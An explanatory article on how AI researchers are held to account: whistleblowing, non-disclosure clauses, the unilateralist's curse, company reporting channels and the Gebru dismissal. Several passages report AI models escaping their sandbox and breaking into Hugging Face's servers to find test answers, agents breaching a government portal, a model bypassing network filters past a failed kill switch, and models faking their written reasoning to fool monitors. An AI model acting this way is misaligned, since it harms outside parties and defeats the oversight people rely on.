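# Social accountability for AI researchers: whistleblowing, peer scrutiny and public pressure

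## How AI researchers are held to account

Social accountability for AI researchers is how colleagues, other scientists and the public make the people who build AI answer for their work. It includes objections inside companies, reports to regulators, open letters, resignations, ethical review of research papers and public condemnation of particular projects. Most recent disputes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

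Employees matter a great deal to accountability because they see the work first. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 arguing that people like them were among the few who could hold AI companies to account. They wrote that the companies had only weak duties to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

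### What outsiders cannot see

A developer trains a model, tests it and may use it internally before anyone outside can try it. The company keeps the model, the test results and the records of what went wrong on its own computers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether anyone could release them safely. Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and readers cannot check it against the models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

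An unreleased model can harm people who have never heard of it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) also breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that delivers Australia's health and social payments. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has warned more than 100 outside organisations. The company was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data at that point, so it did not yet know the full extent of the problem.

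Even a published figure can be hard for outsiders to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases. Most had no known effect in the real world, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes, and many had not become public. Laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate produces a large count. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs of one test, though the company stressed that the model had no other way to complete the task. Outsiders would need the records behind the count to judge how serious the incidents are.

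Secrecy would matter more if AI models took over AI research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human work. A related term is a self-modifying system, an AI system that can change its own code, training or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a system is unconstrained when no human must approve the changes. RSI could run entirely inside one company, with fewer people to notice a fault, though researchers dispute how near it is and whether work towards it deserves condemnation.

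### The actor and the forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word is often used more loosely to praise openness or good conduct, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether any accountability exists. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but the definition also applies fairly easily to a laboratory. The actor may be a researcher, a team or a whole company, and the conduct may be an experiment, a training run or a release.

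The definition requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity and a damaged career, and the forum need not impose them itself. An auditor who uncovers waste usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads the audit can put pressure on the minister. For the same reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. A company that publishes a safety report has supplied useful material, but it has not yet answered to a particular person or body that can question it about what the report leaves out. Accountability also comes after the actor has acted, although people who expect awkward questions often change their plans beforehand.

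Six forums matter most for AI research, and their powers differ widely.

Colleagues can question a plan before work on it starts, refuse to help, or leave. Wiblin, who advocates more such pressure, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and partly because they fear losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong. Managers can stop the work, but they are usually also responsible for meeting its deadlines.

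Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties where a law lets them, and otherwise they have to ask for cooperation. When the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, it had no specific authority to block the model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relationship with the government.

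Reviewers decide which papers a conference or journal accepts. Some also carry out ethics review, an independent assessment of a study's possible harms. In 2020 the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading venue for AI research, began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement describing the work's possible effects on society, including harms. Journalists can ask researchers anything and publish their replies, but cannot compel them to answer. Members of the public can protest, vote, or stop using a product. Bovens was unsure whether citizens and interest groups amount to a full forum, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction, and the actor may face no clearly defined body that it must answer to.

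A forum also has to work out whom to blame, which is difficult when so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. OpenAI found in its own technical report that it had inadvertently trained the models involved to cheat and to communicate with each other. Responsibility might lie with whoever designed the training, whoever set up the test, or the executives who set the pace. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, blame the person at the top, blame every member, or judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens finds the last of these the fairest, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to apply to an AI company, because the company holds the records of who did what.

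### One concern, step by step

In an invented case, Ruth, an engineer at a frontier developer, is checking the logs of a training run for a model that writes software. She finds that the model has been sending requests to a hospital's appointment server, outside its sandbox, although nobody told it to. On Monday her team will start a second run with the same set-up and ten times as many copies of the model.

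She became concerned only because she read the right log. On a busier day she might have missed it, and a colleague on another team might not have had access to it. The logs can also be misleading. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Mills's sources claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes omit that reasoning or write a false version that satisfies the monitors.

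Ruth then tells her team lead what she found and asks him to postpone Monday's run. He may have good reasons to refuse. Another engineer may have already closed the gap, or the requests may have been harmless. But Ruth might never have raised it, because he writes her performance review. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes similar pressure in the natural sciences, where doctoral students depend on a senior scientist for money, materials and direction. She adds that established scientists often keep their worries about extreme risks private too.

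Ruth fears retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, legal threats or blacklisting in response to a report. Boot (2022) writes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that whistleblowers have also been bullied and even imprisoned. Employers and employees often disagree about whether retaliation took place. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

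If the team lead says no, Ruth can use an internal channel, a route for raising concerns inside the organisation, sometimes anonymously. This works if the report reaches someone who can halt the run and has no stake in defending it. OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described this as a major conflict of interest. An internal report can also succeed completely without the public hearing about it, for example if the company cancels Monday's run and warns the hospital. Such successes leave little trace outside the company, so it is hard to say how often internal channels work.

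Suppose nothing happens and Ruth considers going to a regulator or a journalist. She has to decide whether that is morally right, and she also has to read her contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to share confidential information, and the logs are certainly confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise her employer, even with information that is already public.

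OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between signing such a clause and keeping their vested shares, which they had already earned. At least one former employee who refused reported giving up shares worth several times the family's net worth. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, as Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the term.

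The law overrides some of these promises. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it says, who receives it and what the reporter believed. Ruth would have to work out whether hers qualifies. If she works in the United States, she cannot yet rely on a federal statute written for her situation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026. Company executives worry that generous protection would let staff give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, a fear that Transformer considers justified.

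Suppose Ruth talks to a reporter anyway, but anonymously. Readers then have to understand the story, believe it and care. Anonymity protects her, but it also prevents a legislator who reads the article from calling her in to ask what was in the logs. After Axios published its report on unreleased models in November 2026, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* collects these reactions, most of which came within a day. Nobody had yet required the companies to answer questions.

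Finally, the work may or may not change. Ruth's employer might cut the model off from the internet, delay the run, or wait for the attention to pass. A rival might carry on with the same method. Work can also change without outside disclosure. In September 2026, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged a model that had bypassed network filters during training, and a person acknowledged the alert within minutes. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to Tom's Hardware.

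### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaking, resignation and peer criticism

News reports use several words for what Ruth might do, often interchangeably. They differ in who speaks, what that person reveals, and to whom.

Dissent is open disagreement with a decision, and it does not have to reveal anything secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards. According to Sherry, Kokotajlo recalled that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed.

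A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. A stricter definition, in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, requires a justified belief in serious wrongdoing, an intention to stop it, and a recipient the person is not authorised to contact. Under that definition, Ruth's report through the company's own channel would not count. Frances Haugen, who revealed information about Meta from inside the company, is a familiar example from the technology industry. Companies sometimes reject the label and call the source a disgruntled employee.

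Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, for whatever reason. A leak can also be whistleblowing, which is much of the reason people confuse the two. Kumar and Santoro (2017), in *A justification of whistleblowing*, ask whether the person had a proper intent and whether the information serves the public interest, for instance by revealing an injustice to people who did not know they had suffered it. A leak motivated by spite or gossip would fail that test. The leak of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately is harder to judge. Wiblin drew on the leaked text to argue that the bill would make it extremely hard for anyone to halt a dangerous training run. But circulating a draft bill is ordinary lobbying, so whoever leaked it exposed something of public interest without necessarily exposing wrongdoing.

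Resigning can be a form of protest. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI responded that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* gives both positions.

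Peer criticism comes from people in the same field, who may have no tie to the organisation and usually work from published or presented research. In a well-known example from biology, scientists at a 1973 conference presented experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and several people who heard about the work wrote to the US national academies to ask for a study of the hazards. Paul Berg, whose own laboratory did some of the early work, then led a second letter asking colleagues to voluntarily put off certain experiments until they could meet, though no harm had yet occurred. According to Sundaram, scientists kept to the pause as far as anyone can tell, and the guidelines they agreed in 1975 at Asilomar, California, became the basis for much of the regulation that followed. The biologists could object because they had heard the results at a conference, whereas a scientist at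 a rival company would never see Ruth's logs. Critics of Asilomar point out that about 150 molecular biologists attended but only one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Some observers have also asked whether the scientists were acting mainly to head off stricter rules from outside.

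## Deciding whether to speak up

An engineer in Ruth's position in the invented case above has to decide whether she owes anyone a warning, how much she trusts her evidence, and whether she can bear the consequences. She may raise a false alarm or keep quiet about a real danger.

### Responsibility for foreseeable harm

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable harms of their work, just as everyone else is. People must not be reckless (knowingly exposing others to unreasonable risk) or negligent (overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Laypeople often cannot tell what a piece of research might lead to, so Douglas asks what competent colleagues in the field could have foreseen, and does not blame a researcher for a harm that nobody in her field could have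 imagined.

Douglas also considers what could excuse scientists from this duty. One excuse would be that knowledge is so valuable that no harm could outweigh it, which she finds implausible. Another would be that someone else weighs the harms for them. That person would have to follow the research closely and have the power to stop it, so scientists would lose much of their freedom to choose what they work on. She expects most of them would rather keep that freedom and accept the responsibility.

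The usual reply is that other people decide how to use the results. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued similarly in 1947 that scientists could rarely predict the uses of a discovery and that society as a whole should deal with them. This is fairly convincing for a researcher who publishes a general method for training neural networks, which thousands of people might use for different purposes. It is much less convincing for someone who tests a model that her employer will release next week. Her managers make the final decision, but they can only weigh dangers they know about, so she should at least tell them about any she finds.

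Scientists can also misjudge the dangers they foresee. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. Rotblat first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, on this account, started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb.

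### De George's conditions and Davis's alternative

Telling a manager is one thing, and telling the public is another. Richard De George, a business ethicist, worked out conditions for going public in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, an employee may go public if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
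2. she has reported the threat to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern;
3. her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

4. she has documents, or can get them, that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right;
5. she has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

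Many whistleblowers raise concerns with their employer first. According to 2021 figures, about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had done so. The figures appear in *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a lower share, half, among 30 well-known whistleblowers from many industries.

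Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that conditions like De George's fit few actual whistleblowers. Many expose wrongs that threaten nobody with physical harm, such as cover-ups, and many speak too late to prevent anything. Roger Boisjoly, for example, an engineer who urged his managers not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, testified about it only after the shuttle broke up, killing seven people. De George's theory also treats whistleblowing as a kind of rescue, and we do not usually expect people to ruin themselves to rescue strangers.

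Davis instead bases the duty on complicity, the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act on the public's behalf, if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily. She must also believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She does not have to show that anyone will be harmed or that speaking out will work.

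Suppose Ruth has weaker evidence than before. She writes safety tests for a model that is supposed to refuse to help people make dangerous pathogens. In two of forty runs with prompts that look less like a test, the model gave useful help. It might behave worse when nobody seems to be testing it, or her prompts might be faulty. The release is on Thursday, her team lead has told her not to worry, and no law forbids releasing the model.

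On De George's conditions, Ruth has no duty to go public, because two odd results would not convince an impartial observer. It is unclear whether she is even permitted to. The harm would be serious, but De George writes of harm that the company *will* do, and she only suspects it. If reasonable suspicion is enough, she may go public only after trying every route inside the company, which she could hardly do by Thursday. The release is legal, but that makes no difference because De George's conditions concern harm. However, because he requires documents before there is a duty to go public, a company can reduce the number of staff who have that duty by letting fewer of them see the full test results.

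Davis's theory works better when there is no proof of harm. Ruth might reasonably think it reckless, and so wrong, to release the model without following up her results, even if the model later turns out to be safe. If the company also cites her tests as evidence of safety, her work contributes to the wrong, and she has a duty to speak out. But if another team had already checked those two runs and found a fault in the prompts, there was no wrongdoing and she had no duty, though she could not have known it. Under the theory, a colleague who sees the same results also has no duty to speak out if their work is unconnected with the release.

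De George's conditions are easier for Ruth to use, because she can check whether she has documents and whether she has raised the problem with her managers, but not whether her belief is true. Whistleblower protection laws set their own standards of belief. Either way, she has to rely heavily on her own reading of the evidence.

### The unilateralist's curse

That reading is riskier when several people could act on the same information. Suppose ten insiders know about a security flaw in a model, and revealing it now would do more harm than good because criminals would exploit it before the company could fix it. All ten want what is best for the public, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure would be beneficial. The probability that all ten keep quiet is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them discloses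 the flaw, and a single disclosure is enough to cause the harm even if the other nine judged correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If *N* people each independently have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The name comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the person who discloses is the one with the highest estimate of the benefit, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even if the average is accurate and nobody is selfish or biased.

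In their model, *p* also depends on how bad the disclosure would be. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the value is positive. The chance of a mistaken disclosure is then about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

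People who know about the curse can partly correct for it by asking, before they act, whether disclosure would still look worthwhile if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad disclosures are equally common, two people should each act only if they estimate the value of disclosure at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who take their own fallibility into account largely avoid the problem. But to calculate the right threshold, Ruth would need to know roughly how many colleagues have seen the same evidence and how often they misjudge such things, and she probably knows neither.

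In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that publishing might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

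### When everyone waits for someone else

The same arithmetic applies when someone ought to speak out. Suppose ten people know of a real danger and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that somebody reports it. That is much better than relying on one person, but the public still hears nothing in about a third of such cases.

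Secrecy inside companies makes silence more likely. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, estimates in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to frontier AI to notice the gravest problems. Far fewer would know about any particular one. The host, Nathan Labenz, cites a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. If three people know of the danger instead of ten, the chance that anyone reports it falls from 65 to 27 percent.

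The 40 percent and 65 percent figures both assume that insiders' decisions are statistically independent, which is rarely true in a company. If all ten insiders read the same faulty log and reasoned identically, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be 5 percent instead of 40. But if all ten feared the same manager to the same degree, the chance of a report about the real danger could fall from 65 percent to 10. Actual cases lie between these extremes. People also respond to what they expect of each other, and someone who assumes that a colleague has already reported the problem may not report it.

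Talking to colleagues also changes the figures. If the ten people in the first example vote, and disclose only if at least six are in favour, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls to about three in a million. This still assumes that their mistakes are independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

When the danger is real, whether a vote helps depends on why people were silent. If each has only a 10 percent chance of reporting because most do not see the danger, a vote will almost always go against a report. If each instead has a 70 percent chance of recognising the danger but is afraid to act alone, a majority will favour a report about 85 percent of the time, compared with the original 65 percent, though someone must still make the report. The voting rule also matters. If the group requires unanimity and each member has a 90 percent chance of recognising the danger, they will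 all agree only 35 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the curse, in which any one person can block a good initiative, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto.

Asking around has its own risks, because explaining the problem may already disclose it. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and worried that the testing was too limited and the safety measures did not work. He consulted friends in AI safety, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and by his account the company dismissed him from the testing programme for doing so. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant to make such consultation safer. It finds independent experts who answer an insider's questions anonymously, without the insider having to share confidential information or name an employer. This could reduce both false alarms and silence, but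 only if the question still makes sense without the confidential details.

Bostrom and colleagues go further and propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone until the bias towards action disappears. If they can't hold a vote, for example, they could imagine how one would go and follow the result. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, raises an obvious objection, since most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. The paper concedes that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the same forum, emphasizes that concession.

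The paper offers several replies. We may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well than those that turned out badly. People in the past may also have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of dissent. The imagined vote could also include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers. This last point is important for AI companies because a vote among current staff would leave out the public, who would bear much of the harm, and anyone who had already left because they thought the work too dangerous.

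### Why people stay silent

The available evidence mostly suggests that insiders are too reluctant to speak up, whereas the principle of conformity is good advice only if they are too ready to. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what ethical concerns of any kind they had encountered and what they had done about them. The engineers' concerns included military uses and privacy. Insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need help building the power, including collective power, to resolve ethical problems, and that teaching them to spot such problems is not enough.

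*It's about power* surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents, some of them at nonprofits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. That breadth is useful, but few of them can have faced a choice like Ruth's, and the sample is too small to estimate how common silence is.

Later research suggests the same. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers readily identified risks and safeguards but felt unable to act on them. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed, and Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said that raising concerns hurt them professionally. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (Holloway-Brown, 2026), an article for the news site IT Brew, reports a separate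 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though they may not have seen a danger in time to report it.

AIWI has surveyed staff at frontier developers, and Koch described early results to The Cognitive Revolution while the survey was still running. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. One worried about turning a minor issue into a major crisis, a concern much like the one behind the unilateralist's curse. None of the respondents was confident that the government would understand or act on a report, and more than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Of those whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55 percent did not know it existed. AIWI also quotes a respondent who expected the use of official channels to lead to "subtle,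 indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

These percentages call for caution because AIWI recruited partly through its own network, so people already interested in whistleblowing may have been more likely to respond, and Koch gave no sample size. The results also support AIWI's own campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's current survey, developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at six companies and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These questions should keep out impostors, but they do not make the sample representative.

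Beri and Baker studied thirty cases of whistleblowing. In at least 40 percent of them, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Fear of retaliation and fear of losing social standing were about equally common. Only two of the thirty whistleblowers seem to have hesitated because of what disclosure would do to the organisation. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases, and whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43 to 57 percent. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unclear. Four people received death threats. At least 87 percent seem to have had a moral motive, though at least a third also had a grudge.

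Beri and Baker drew these cases, which span 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample contains only people who spoke out and became well known. It cannot show how many others saw similar wrongdoing and said nothing. The retaliation figures may also be too high, since a dismissal makes a better news story than a problem a manager quietly fixed.

Newer cases from technology companies suggest that insiders now try harder to hide their identity. Only 13 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers sought anonymity, whereas AIWI found sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. AIWI compared these with six named whistleblowers, whose cases had unfolded over many years. One of the six, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but has not found work since. AIWI did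 not ask the companies to confirm its accounts. Insiders who stay anonymous may still be identified. According to one of the sixteen disclosures, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press.

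## Raising a concern inside an AI company

A company's internal channel often decides how far a concern gets, and its rules affect how much a person risks by raising one.

### What a working channel needs

Ruth, the engineer in the invented case, has two worrying results out of forty. Her team lead has told her not to worry, and the release is on Thursday. OpenAI publishes its reporting rules in full, so readers can check what the rules would do for someone like her. OpenAI (2026) expanded its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the new version as the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI was partly judging its own advice, because it had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version.

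A reporting channel should be open to anyone who might notice a danger, including contractors and people who have left. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires companies to protect them.

Ruth's report should reach someone who can delay the release and is not responsible for meeting its deadline. That person also has to understand the results, but the people who understand them best probably work on the same model. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous line. Staff who cannot settle a safety concern with their colleagues can now take it to the Compliance team, which consults experts inside the company. Compliance is further from the product than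 a team lead, but the experts it consults could include the people whose judgement Ruth doubts. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct, but it makes no such promise for safety concerns.

Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024. Compliance staff can send questions through the line without learning who is answering, and OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify that person. Anonymity would help Ruth less than someone reporting a well-known problem, because the content of her report would identify her if only she and one colleague ran those forty tests.

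OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It may also follow up 30 to 45 days after some investigations to ask whether anyone has retaliated. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns, although California's SB 53 requires large developers to update people who use their anonymous channels. Even a 30-day limit would be too late for Ruth, whose model comes out this week. She needs a rule that a serious report delays the release, or at least reaches whoever approves the release before it happens.

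Ruth would also need someone to appeal to if Compliance disagreed with her. At OpenAI, Compliance can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But Compliance makes that choice, and the policy mentions no right for employees to appeal to the board themselves. Compliance can also conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information, and take the concern no further. This rule is usually sensible, because researchers often disagree in good faith and a company cannot reopen every argument. But Ruth may believe that the right people know everything she knows and are about to do something reckless anyway.

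OpenAI lets staff go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. This freedom does not cover journalists or AI safety nonprofits, except in a few circumstances where EU law protects public disclosure. OpenAI also lists using unapproved communication channels and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties as examples of misconduct. Both rules became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

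### What other companies disclose

Outsiders know less about other companies' channels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic had publicly named three routes for reporting safety concerns and had given the institute more detail in a survey. Anthropic had not published its full policy at the time, and neither had xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since rewritten, also promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy. Reports about the officer in charge could go to the board. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy.

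The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. The table combines the governance grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) with what each company had disclosed about its channel for raising concerns.

| Company | Disclosure about its reporting channel | Governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named three routes; full policy not public in November 2025 | B |
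| OpenAI | Full policy public since 2024, expanded in January 2026 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Credited by Tegmark with more openness in December 2025 | C− |
| Meta | Reasonable policy, according to the institute, but poor practice | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | No clear channel | D− |
| Z.ai | No clear channel | F |
| DeepSeek | No clear channel | F |
| xAI | Policy existed but was not public in November 2025 | F |

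Seven outside experts graded each company's governance on four indicators. Three cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems. The fourth covers the company's structure. The experts each chose how to weight the indicators, so a company can publish more of its policy than a rival and still get a lower grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and before former DeepMind staff revealed a lifetime ban on criticising Google.

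A written policy may also have little effect in practice. The institute's reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable written policy but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Warnings that change nothing

A concern can reach the right people and still have no effect. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account from a letter, citing The New York Times, that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the break-in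 more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This suggests that the employees had found a real weakness, though monitors can more easily catch an incident their designers already know about.

OpenAI employees had also been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to five unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They told leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. Some employees came to think that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In October 2026 federal agents arrested one of its engineers and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

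In both cases the leaders had heard the warning and carried on. Under OpenAI's current policy, Compliance could have reviewed either complaint and found that the right people had made an informed decision.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Companies can also use their control over publication. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with Google colleagues and outside academics, including the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent language without understanding it. Google was building such models, and its researchers needed the company's approval to publish.

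Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. By her account, they would not say who had criticised it or let her discuss the criticisms properly. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet her conditions, which included explaining who had reviewed the paper and how. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about the decision and Google's record on diversity. Google then told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

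Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks, but the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers thought the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean described Gebru's conditions as an ultimatum and her departure as a resignation.

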